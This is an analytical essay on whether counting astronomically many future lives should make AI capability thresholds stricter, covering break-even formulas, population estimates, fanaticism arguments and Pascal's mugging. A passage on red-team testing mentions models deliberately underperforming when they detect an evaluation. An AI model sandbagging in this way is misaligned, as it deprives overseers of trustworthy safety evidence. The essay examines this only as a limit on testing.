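# Objections to letting vast future populations set AI capability thresholds

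## How do future lives enter an AI capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator treats an AI system as dangerous and requires further measures, such as stronger safeguards, a delay or a ban. The ability might be guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published such thresholds in 2023 and 2024, and other companies have followed. A dangerous system reaches the public without protection if the threshold is too high, while setting it too low deprives people of a system that would have done them no harm.

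One way to set the threshold is to weigh the loss from a catastrophe against the loss from caution. Some philosophers hold that the loss from human extinction includes everyone who would otherwise have lived afterwards, and the lower published estimates of that number are around a hundred trillion. If the loss is that large, even a minute probability of catastrophe can outweigh almost any loss from caution.

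The case for strict thresholds does not depend on counting future lives. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do much more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters "even if future generations do not matter at all", because such events could kill billions of people who are already alive. Older industries are also subject to very strict limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation rules under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations, which accept an accident killing 1,000 people only at a likelihood of one in 100 billion per year. Concern for passengers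 and neighbours is enough to justify limits like these. The dispute here is over thresholds that are strict because of the size of the future population.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or a society will accept. For example, Koessler and colleagues describe a threshold under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. British nuclear regulators similarly regard a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

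A capability threshold usually doesn't include the probability of harm. It specifies something the system can do and treats that ability as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) objects that this captures the possibility of harm but neglects much of what makes harm likely or unlikely, such as who wants to attack whom. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it attached no quantitative probability to any specific risk. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold stricter even when future generations are given no weight. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that ignores likelihood may restrict an ability that would have done little damage because criminals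 had no access to the model or because society had strengthened its defences.

Companies base thresholds on capabilities because these are easier to measure than risk. There is little record of past AI accidents, so risk estimates rest mostly on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company or regulator first decide how much risk it will accept, then build a risk model that maps the routes from a system's capabilities to actual harm. The capability threshold is the level at which the model's estimated risk would exceed the accepted limit. They add that risk estimates are, for now, too unreliable to be the only basis for setting the threshold.

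*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of such a model. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. It does this for a world with the AI system and a world without it, then adds up the differences across all routes. Future people enter the model through the harm from each success. If harm means deaths and damage among people now living, the worst possible event kills about eight billion people. If it also includes everyone who would have lived later, the harm from the same event can be a million times as large, or far larger, although nothing about the system or its users has changed.

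An AI capability threshold looks like an engineering figure but includes a value judgement. Koessler and colleagues list how much to value future generations among the hard normative choices that any risk threshold involves, along with how much to value a human life and how cautious to be under great uncertainty. They also rightly point out that companies already make these choices implicitly every time they release a model.

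### Weighing the two mistakes

A regulator commits a false negative by treating a dangerous system as safe, and a false positive by treating a safe system as dangerous. Both errors will happen because the tests are indirect. Evaluators cannot ethically check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes substitutes such as testing whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Evaluators also cannot test constantly, so developers add a safety buffer and aim to raise the alarm before a model reaches the threshold. A wider buffer reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

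The usual way to weigh one mistake against the other is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an introductory essay, compares a charity that is certain to save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but it saves ten lives in expectation, so a person who maximises expected value gives to it.

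Applied to a threshold, the reasoning runs as follows. Let p be the probability, given all the test results, that a system is dangerous. Let L be the cost of a false negative and C the cost of a false positive. Leaving the system undesignated has an expected cost of p × L, since the loss occurs only if the system is in fact dangerous. Designating it as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, since that cost is wasted only if the system is safe. Designation is the cheaper course when

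p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C + L) > C, so the break-even probability is

p* = C / (C + L).

The regulator should designate above p* but not below it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same rule for releasing AI models, stated in odds. Under that rule, a model should be released only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than C to L.

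The rule applies to one system at a time, but it also sets the threshold. If the probability of danger rises with capability, the threshold belongs at the capability level where that probability reaches p*. Anything that lowers p* therefore lowers the threshold to include weaker systems.

Suppose a false positive does harm equivalent to losing one million lives, perhaps by delaying medicines. If a false negative kills all eight billion people alive and nothing else counts, p* is 1 million divided by 8,001 million, or about 1 in 8,000. That is already demanding, even without counting future people. If L also includes future people and totals 10^16 lives (1 followed by 16 zeros), p* drops to about 1 in 10 billion. As L grows with C held fixed, p* tends to zero, so any given probability above zero eventually becomes too high to let a system through.

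The example makes three generous assumptions. First, it assumes that every missed danger leads to extinction. If only one in a thousand did, L would shrink a thousandfold and p* would rise from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million. Second, it assumes that correct designation always prevents the disaster, but a ban in one country may leave developers elsewhere free to build the same thing. If designation averts only a tenth of the danger, the formula should use only a tenth of L. Third, it leaves long-run losses out of C, though a mistaken ban might cause some. Correcting the first two assumptions raises p*, but a factor of ten or a thousand makes little difference to a number like 10^16.

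In theory, such a standard would require less testing than one might expect. Kaur considers a tester who starts with even odds between two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the tester needs 915 independent prompts without a single harmful answer before release makes sense. In the example with 10^16 lives, the ratio is 10 billion, and the same formula gives about 4,600 prompts. The increase is this small because each harmless answer shifts the odds by the same factor, so the number of prompts required grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Rarer harms require more testing. At a rate of one in 10,000, the same change in the ratio raises the requirement from about 92,000 prompts to about 460,000, well above the 100,000 that Kaur uses as a feasible maximum.

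But that arithmetic assumes the test works. Models can underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation, as Kaur acknowledges. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a dangerous model would spot the test and behave well throughout. Then, starting from even odds, no number of harmless answers can bring the probability of danger much below one in a million. That is far below the limit of 1 in 8,000 for a regulator who counts only living people, but ten thousand times too high for one who counts 10^16 lives. The second regulator would therefore have to reject every model, however well it performed on the test.

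Errors in L are equally serious. Once L is much larger than C, overstating L tenfold lowers p* about tenfold. *Dark Speculation* (2025) defines a "red line event" as one whose expected value would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and discusses what happens if the regulator has dramatically overestimated its probability or severity. The severity estimate depends almost entirely on how many future people could be lost.

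### How many future lives?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Shulman and Thornley explain that a nuclear war that killed billions of people would not count if humanity recovered, even if recovery took many thousands of years. Philosophers sometimes use the term "astronomical stakes" for the full value of all the future lives that such a catastrophe would prevent.

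These stakes are the main support for strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the main consideration in today's most important choices. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) claim in *The case for strong longtermism* that, in such choices, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits there than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from roughly a century from now. They initially judge options by expected value and measure value by total welfare, so a happy life adds the same amount whenever it occurs.

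The figure of 10^16 future lives comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom supposed that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, that makes 10^16 lives, without space settlement or digital minds. Adding space settlement gave a lower bound of 10^34 years of biological human life. Assuming instead that most future minds run on computers gave 10^54 years of subjective experience. These two larger figures count years rather than lives, so comparing them with the first requires dividing them by the length of a life.

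Greaves and MacAskill take their scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Each figure is the number of centuries a civilisation lasts multiplied by the number of lives it can support per century. The last column below adds the break-even probability for a threshold, with C still at one million lives and the scenario assumed to be certain if humanity survives.

| Scenario | Duration in years | Lives per century | Future lives | Break-even probability |
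|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, biological | 1 million | 10^10 | 10^14 | 1 in 10^8 |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 1 million | 10^14 | 10^18 | 1 in 10^12 |
| Solar System, biological | 10 billion | 10^19 | 10^27 | 1 in 10^21 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion | 10^23 | 10^30 | 1 in 10^24 |
| Milky Way, biological | 10 trillion | 10^25 | 10^36 | 1 in 10^30 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion | 10^34 | 10^45 | 1 in 10^39 |

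The first row uses the typical lifespan of a mammal species, a million years, so its total is a hundred times lower than Bostrom's earthbound figure. Space settlement raises the total because it provides more room, sunlight and time. Digital minds raise it further because they could live in places that would kill a human body and could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently. Greaves and MacAskill regard neither development as certain, but they argue that it would be overconfident to be near-certain that neither will happen, since there is no known scientific obstacle to either.

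An expected-value calculation weights the population in each scenario by its probability, so the largest populations can dominate the total. A 0.01% credence in a biological civilisation that fills the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives, and how a person spreads the other 99.99% over the smaller scenarios barely matters. Pessimism has little effect by comparison, since a 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the total.

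Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24. They recognise the worry that such an estimate depends entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios, so they also run their argument on two lower figures. The first, 10^14, leaves out space and digital minds. The second, 10^18, would follow from a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario and no credence in anything larger. Newberry's estimate is higher, at about 10^30, mostly digital people living away from the Earth, or about 10^28 on extremely pessimistic assumptions about expansion into space. Other philosophers doubt that the expected number is nearly so large.

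The threshold depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. With C at one million lives, 10^14 future lives put p* at 1 in 100 million, and 10^24 put it at 1 in 10^18. Both probabilities are far below what any present test of an AI system could establish, yet they differ by a factor of ten billion. The value of reducing extinction risk can vary by the same factor. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest figure, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives, and on their main figure it is worth 10^16.

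Besides population figures, the calculation needs the moral claim that the absence of those people would be a loss on the same scale as their number. Shulman and Thornley note that many people reject this claim. They add that a government that based policy on it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk.

### Three objections

Critics can call such a policy fanatical because it prefers any chance, however small, of a large enough prize to any sure good. They can also say that it invites exploitation. In the case philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone with no evidence gets their way simply by promising or threatening consequences large enough to outweigh everything else in the calculation. Critics can also object on political grounds that a threshold binds developers and users who may reasonably reject the value it places on people who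 do not yet exist.

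## What is fanaticism, and can it be rejected?

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) compares getting a modest value v for certain with taking a gamble that yields a much larger value V with a tiny probability ε, and otherwise nothing. Fanaticism, as decision theorists use the word, is the claim that for every ε above zero and every finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the gamble better.

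Fanaticism therefore implies that, for any probability and any sure good, some prize is big enough to make the gamble better. In Wilkinson's example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it has a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. A donor who maximises expected value funds the research, however small that chance is. The definition of fanaticism requires only a finite prize, though, so people who think infinite value is impossible cannot dismiss the problem on that ground.

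Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, give a case with finite numbers. Someone can save a hundred lives for sure, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble saves 1,000 lives in expectation, ten times as many as the sure option, so a person who maximises expected value takes it, even though they let a hundred people die and have a 99.9999999999% chance of saving nobody. This one choice doesn't show whether someone is a fanatic. A person who takes the gamble might refuse any prize at even lower odds, and a person who refuses it might accept the same odds for a quintillion lives.

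Thresholds are meant to avoid losses rather than win prizes. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines a matching claim for losses, called negative fanaticism. For any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that it is better to suffer the smaller loss for certain than to run that probability of the larger one. It is often sensible to make a sacrifice that will probably achieve nothing. In Russell's example, Kayla has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday party to avoid the risk of giving her grandfather COVID-19. She is very probably disappointing her mother for no benefit, but there is a real risk of grave harm. Negative fanaticism extends her reasoning to every probability above zero.

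### How a threshold inherits the problem

The break-even rule designates a system as dangerous when p is above C / (C + L). Rearranged, the condition is

L > C × (1 − p) / p.

For any C and any p above zero, a large enough L meets the rule's condition. If L has no limit, the rule is negative fanaticism applied to AI systems, because the regulator accepts an almost certain loss of C to avoid a probability p of losing L, no matter how small p is.

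If C is one million lives, a 1 in 10^100 chance of danger would be enough for designation only if L exceeded 10^106 lives, far more than any of Newberry's scenarios contains.

A regulator who writes a fixed number into the rule is not a fanatic in the strict sense, because p* then has a floor. But that floor depends entirely on an estimate of how many people there could be, not on a judgement that some chances are too small to act on. If a physicist found room for a thousand times as many people, the floor would drop by a factor of a thousand.

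Switching to another theory of value does little to avoid fanaticism. Wilkinson points out that almost any plausible theory of value leads to fanatical verdicts when combined with expected value. This includes theories based on average rather than total welfare, where a single, enormously long happy life can replace the enormous population in the argument.

### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to reject. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by a tenth of a percent.

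| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 0.905 |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks good, but someone who makes all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life for practically nothing and dies that night.

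Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into a proof that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three awkward features. A theory is reckless if, for any finite payoff and any positive probability, it ranks some larger finite payoff at that probability above the original payoff for sure. This is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. A theory is timid if a slight drop in the probability of some payoff can outweigh any increase in its size, however strictly one defines "slight". A theory is non-transitive if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

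The proof starts with any certain payoff. Unless the theory is timid, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight drop in probability, so there is a better gamble with a slightly lower chance of paying out. Repeating this step makes the probability as low as one likes. If the ranking is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless.

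Few people would want to stay cautious by giving up transitivity. A regulator who preferred a strict threshold to a moderate one, the moderate one to a lax one, and the lax one to the strict one could not defend any of the three, because they would always prefer another. The remaining options are recklessness and timidity.

Risk aversion does not avoid both recklessness and timidity. In the theory of risk that Beckstead and Thomas regard as the best-defended rival to expected utility, a person converts each probability into a decision weight. If someone squares the probabilities, a chance of one in a million counts as one in a trillion. The prize then has to be a trillion times as valuable as the sure thing rather than a million times, but such a prize still exists if value has no upper limit. For losses, this kind of risk aversion makes the problem worse, because it gives extra weight to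 the worst outcomes and so lowers thresholds. The familiar ways to avoid recklessness are to cap value or ignore tiny probabilities, and Beckstead and Thomas show that both lead to timidity.

They also argue that timidity is harder to accept than it sounds. Given a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, a timid person might hold that a 9.9% chance would not be better, however many lives it saved. Suppose the raffle is changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time the mechanism fails and the ticket saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. A second change raises the prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a failure saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. If every change was an improvement, the last raffle is better than the first, and the timid person was wrong.

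These arguments are strong against timidity as a general theory, but weaker against someone choosing an AI threshold, because they need prizes too large for any universe we know of. Newberry's largest scenario contains 10^45 lives, so only 45 tenfold increases separate it from a single life. Accepting 45 of the devil's trades lowers the probability of success from certainty to just under 96%, which few people would call reckless. Lowering it to about one in 35 trillion over the same 45 steps would require halving it each time. It is much less obvious that a reasonable person must accept every such trade.

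### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd to them. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are a poor guide. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who round 1% down to zero will naturally feel that one in a trillion is no chance at all. This weakens the appeal to intuition, though perhaps not by much, because the people in these experiments ignored differences that plainly matter, and someone who has thought carefully about what one in a trillion means may still refuse to let a hundred people die for a chance that small.

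Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism uses a chain of small trades like the devil's. Another uses scale independence, the principle that multiplying every value in a choice by the same positive number should not change which option is better. If a 10% chance of saving 20 lives is better than saving one for sure, then a 10% chance of saving 20 million should be better than saving one million for sure.

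If fanaticism is false, then there is some probability, say one in a trillion, at which no finite prize is better than some sure good, say one life. Under scale independence, dividing all the values by a billion doesn't change this ranking, so no finite prize at one in a trillion is better than a billionth of a life, or roughly two and a half seconds. But almost everyone agrees that a 50% chance of a large enough prize is better than one life for sure. So there must be a threshold somewhere between the two probabilities. Just above it, a large enough prize justifies giving up a life, or by the same scaling a million lives, while just below it, no finite prize justifies giving up two and a half seconds. A difference in probability too small for anyone to detect would then determine which of these holds.

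A critic can reject fanaticism by giving up scale independence and treating high-stakes choices differently from low-stakes choices with the same structure. Wilkinson sees this as inconsistent, but many people think it reasonable to be more careful when everything is at stake. That view doesn't support resisting strict thresholds, though, because a regulator who stops lowering the threshold as the possible loss grows becomes less careful relative to the stakes. Beckstead and Thomas describe timidity about losses as a kind of extreme risk-seeking, and they think their arguments are especially strong against it.

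Wilkinson's last two arguments concern people whom nobody can affect. Derek Parfit objected to some moral theories because they make present decisions depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson argues that anyone who denies fanaticism faces a version of this objection, because the value of a gamble will depend on how much good the world already contains. A regulator deciding whether to approve a chatbot might therefore need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The related "Indology objection" is that someone who denies fanaticism may refuse a gamble today even though they are sure that learning more history would lead them to prefer it, whatever they learned.

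### What goes wrong with unlimited gambles

Beckstead and Thomas have a similar argument about distant galaxies, which Russell examines closely. A 10% chance of creating a trillion happy lives is obviously better than a 0.01% chance of creating a thousand. Now suppose that a galaxy beyond our reach will contain a thousand happy people if and only if the trillion-life gamble would succeed. Counting everyone, the choice is between a 10% chance of a trillion and one thousand lives and a 10.01% chance of a thousand. A theory that is timid at these numbers would not rank the trillion-life gamble higher, and the only reason is the people in the other galaxy. Every timid theory has some case of this form, though the numbers may be much larger.

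To rule out such cases, Russell formulates Separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected people to both sides of a comparison never changes which side is better. Combined with the truism that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better than a lower chance of fewer, Separability leads to fanaticism through the same chain of small trades.

But Russell also shows that Separability has a serious problem of its own. Let W be a lottery in which someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip creates two happy lives, heads on the second creates four, on the third eight, and so on without limit. Let X and Y be lotteries with the same probabilities as W, but with every prize one life smaller. W is better than either because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given number of lives and a better chance of reaching some. Few decision theorists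 dispute this principle, which is called stochastic dominance. Separability then implies that W here plus W in a distant galaxy is better than X here plus Y there.

Russell then links the lotteries with one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates a single life, while Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap outcomes. Each lottery keeps its original probabilities.

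| Extra coin | First heads on flip | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads | 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The last two columns match in every row, and would still match however many rows were added. X plus Y is therefore the same as W plus W, so it cannot be worse. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, Separability and stochastic dominance cannot both be true.

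A defender of fanaticism can restrict Separability, for example to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and Russell accepts that restricted principles can still support arguments for fanaticism. But Separability was attractive because people in unreachable galaxies seem irrelevant to what we should do here, however many outcomes a gamble has. Russell finds that the general principle behind Wilkinson's Indology argument is likewise inconsistent with fanaticism, while a restricted version supports it. Russell finds neither argument persuasive, does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and judges that "all of the consistent views that emerge are very strange."

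The lottery W is also a direct problem for the fanatic. Its expected number of lives is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, which is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, an infinite sum. Someone who maximises expected value therefore ranks W above every result it could have, since these are all finite. If they played once and created about a million lives (2^20), they would give them all up to play again, even with only about a one-in-a-million chance of doing better. Beckstead and Thomas show that such conflicts arise for reckless theories in general, whether or not they use expected values. They also argue that reckless theories are "infinity-obsessed", because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above the certainty of any finite one.

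An ordinary-looking estimate of L can turn into an unlimited gamble. Suppose a regulator considers a series of possible future populations, each ten times larger than the last and a tenth as likely. Each one adds the same amount to the expected number of lives, so if there is no largest possible population, the total has no limit. L is then infinite and p* is zero, so the regulator has to restrict even a pocket calculator if there is any conceivable way it could end the world.

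### Tarsney's argument against anti-fanaticism

Because fanaticism faces so many problems, a critic may want to conclude that fanatical choices are irrational. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) calls this view anti-fanaticism. In its narrow form, it holds that for any rational person, there is some sure good and some probability so small that they prefer the sure good to that chance of anything else, however good.

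Tarsney first argues that the narrow form doesn't cover most real decisions. A voter's candidate already has a middling chance of winning, rather than none, and one more vote raises it slightly. Thresholds are similar, because pandemics, nuclear weapons and other AI systems already pose some risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 10% and a new system would add one in a billion, the regulator is choosing between 10% and 10.0000001%. Anyone who thinks it fanatical to sacrifice a million lives to remove a one-in-a-billion risk when there is no other risk will surely think it just as fanatical to sacrifice them to prevent that increase.

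So a critic who wants to respect this intuition needs a general form of anti-fanaticism. On this view, there is some sure improvement and some small probability such that one always prefers the improvement to shifting that much probability from any worse outcome to any better one, however likely the outcomes were beforehand. Tarsney proves that this leads to cyclic preferences.

The proof can be applied to approvals of AI systems. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, exactly one of which is lethal, and nobody knows which. Approving any system saves one million lives, but approving the lethal one also kills 1,001 million people. The regulator prefers a sure gain of one million lives to any reduction of one in a thousand or less in the risk of disaster. Each approval adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, so the regulator approves the systems one by one until all 1,000 are approved. The approvals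 save 1,000 million lives in total, and the lethal system kills 1,001 million people. Each approval looked better than stopping, but the result is certain to be a million lives worse than approving nothing.

Besides the ban on circular preferences, Tarsney assumes only that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse outcome for certain, and that any outcome could be a little better or a little worse. An anti-fanatic who rejects the argument will probably have to accept circular preferences, which Tarsney admits is less troubling if the circle is long. Someone who ignores only probabilities below one in a quadrillion would need at least a quadrillion choices to complete the circle, more than any regulator will ever make. Tarsney still considers circular preferences unacceptable in a theory of rationality, and it is hard to disagree. But for a regulator the danger depends on the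 cut-off, and a policy of ignoring one-in-a-thousand risks could do real damage within a few years.

Capping value, or ignoring tiny probabilities in the more defensible ways, usually avoids circular preferences. But Tarsney points out that these approaches avoid them only by sometimes requiring us to prefer a tiny shift in probability to a substantial sure gain, which their supporters had hoped to rule out.

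### Why this does not prove fanaticism

Tarsney has argued against a requirement to be anti-fanatical. This doesn't show that anyone is required to be fanatical, because both may be permissible.

The argument supports a positive conclusion only if its premises are strengthened, and even then the conclusion is weak. If preferences are fully transitive and complete (for any two options, a rational person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent), then for any sure improvement and any small probability, there is at least one situation in which the small shift in probability wins. In the example, the regulator must stop somewhere before approving the thousandth system. The argument does not establish where, let alone that a large enough L makes every p unacceptable.

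Tarsney doubts that preferences have to be complete. People often lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone torn between a career in law and a career in music will usually remain torn if the law firm adds $100 to the salary, whereas an indifferent person would now choose law. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt a middle position, permissivism, on which a rational person may likewise lack a preference between a sure gain and a remote chance of an enormous one.

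An agent with gaps in their preferences needs some protection against making a series of choices that guarantees a loss. Tarsney proposes a simple rule: whenever the agent chooses one option over another, they must from then on count the chosen option as at least as good, and accept everything that follows from this. Suppose the regulator with 1,000 systems begins with only one firm preference, which is to approve none of them rather than all of them. After they approve 999, their earlier choices require them to rank approving 999 at least as high as approving none. Since they prefer approving none to approving all 1,000, they must refuse the last system.

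This avoids the certain loss, but the regulator has still approved 999 of the 1,000 systems, so there is a 99.9% chance that the lethal one is among them. If it is, the outcome is two million lives worse than approving nothing. Tarsney concedes that pushing anti-fanaticism as far as consistency allows might be unreasonable, but denies that it is obviously irrational. A safety regulator needs a higher standard than avoiding obvious irrationality.

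The same freedom can support a more careful policy. A regulator could approve ten systems, note that the cumulative risk has reached 1%, and decline to approve more. They could also judge a one-in-ten-billion chance of danger too small to justify holding back a useful medicine, without claiming that no loss of life could ever change their mind. But they can't ignore earlier decisions when making new ones, or call a stricter colleague irrational merely for giving more weight to remote risks. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism.

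### What an unwelcome verdict shows

The case of the hundred lives is evidence against expected value theory, but the paradox of the devil's trades shows that it can't refute the theory on its own. Critics sometimes treat the case as if it were a counterexample to a theorem. But every rival theory also has some implication that most people would reject, so how much an unwelcome implication counts against a theory depends on how bad the alternatives are.

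Wilkinson and Barrett both make that comparison. Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option, while Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, sides with common sense. Barrett argues that some arguments for fanaticism count only against the less plausible versions of moderation, and that the more general difficulties for moderates also apply to fanatics. Russell's result about Separability is a good example of a shared difficulty. Fanatics cannot claim to have kept all the attractive principles while their opponents gave some up, since nobody can keep them all.

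For setting thresholds, moderation seems to do better than fanaticism. Most of the problems with moderation arise in cases that no regulator will meet, such as populations far beyond 10^45, galaxies whose inhabitants exist only when a local gamble pays off, or a quadrillion decisions in a row. The problem with fanaticism arises as soon as a regulator has to decide about an ordinary system that has a minute chance of being lethal. A fanatic can fairly reply that philosophers use strange cases to discover which principles are false. That is a good reason to keep looking for a better theory of value, but a weaker reason to impose large and almost certain losses on people now, based on principles that also fail in strange cases.

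But this objection applies only in some cases. Schmidt and Barrett note that institutions usually have a much larger chance of making a difference than individuals do, so they can often act for the long term without relying on tiny probabilities. With C at one million lives, a regulator who counts only living people and one who counts 10^16 future lives disagree only about systems whose probability of danger is between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 8,000. Near the upper end, at 1 in 10,000 for example, the stricter regulator is hardly a fanatic. The charge becomes serious towards the lower end, where a regulator may reasonably decline to follow the formula, and a colleague who follows it cannot show that reason required it.

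## What does Pascal's mugging add?

Philosophers who debate fanaticism usually take the probabilities and the prizes as given. In Pascal's mugging, they come from someone who has no evidence and who gains if other people act on them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced the case in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers "from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the listener hands over five dollars. The carets stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

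Yudkowsky worried about an AI built to follow a formal version of Occam's razor, under which each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Writing 3^^^^3 takes only a few characters, so the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Almost anyone would dismiss the stranger's threat, but the AI might sacrifice the Earth for a tiny increase in the chance of saving 3^^^^3 people.

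In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer and used much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that he will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal sensibly answers that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe. The mugger then says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any finite amount of happiness. Before naming a reward, he asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16.

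The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger now promises 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, which gives an expected value of

10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days.

Pascal values every happy day equally, however many he already has, so he hands over the wallet for an expected profit of 99 days.

The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs anything finite that a person gives up by believing in God. People often reply that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward only atheists. Yudkowsky thought this reply worked because infinite rewards are all the same size and so can cancel out. But finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match, and a tiny mismatch multiplied by an enormous reward is still enormous. When Bostrom's Pascal says he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger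 assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

### Who supplies the numbers

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers stipulated to have the same expected value. In one, a shifty man asks for some pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the other, a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children offers, for the same pocket change, to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days later. Kaczmarek would refuse the man but accept the warlord's offer. Many people would probably do the same, which suggests that they object to something in the mugging besides the low probability.

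Pascal's mugging differs from fanaticism partly because the mugger can make up the size of the reward. If a listener doubts him, he can add zeros until the expected value is high enough to outweigh the doubt. A fanatic given honest estimates may still make strange choices, but someone who accepts the mugger's figures also lets him control what they do.

Holden Karnofsky described the incentive this creates for charities in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). If donors fund the highest estimate, a charity does best by announcing a high figure and hiding any details that might lower it. Donors also have little reason to pay for a sceptical investigation, because giving the money to the charity would seem to do far more good.

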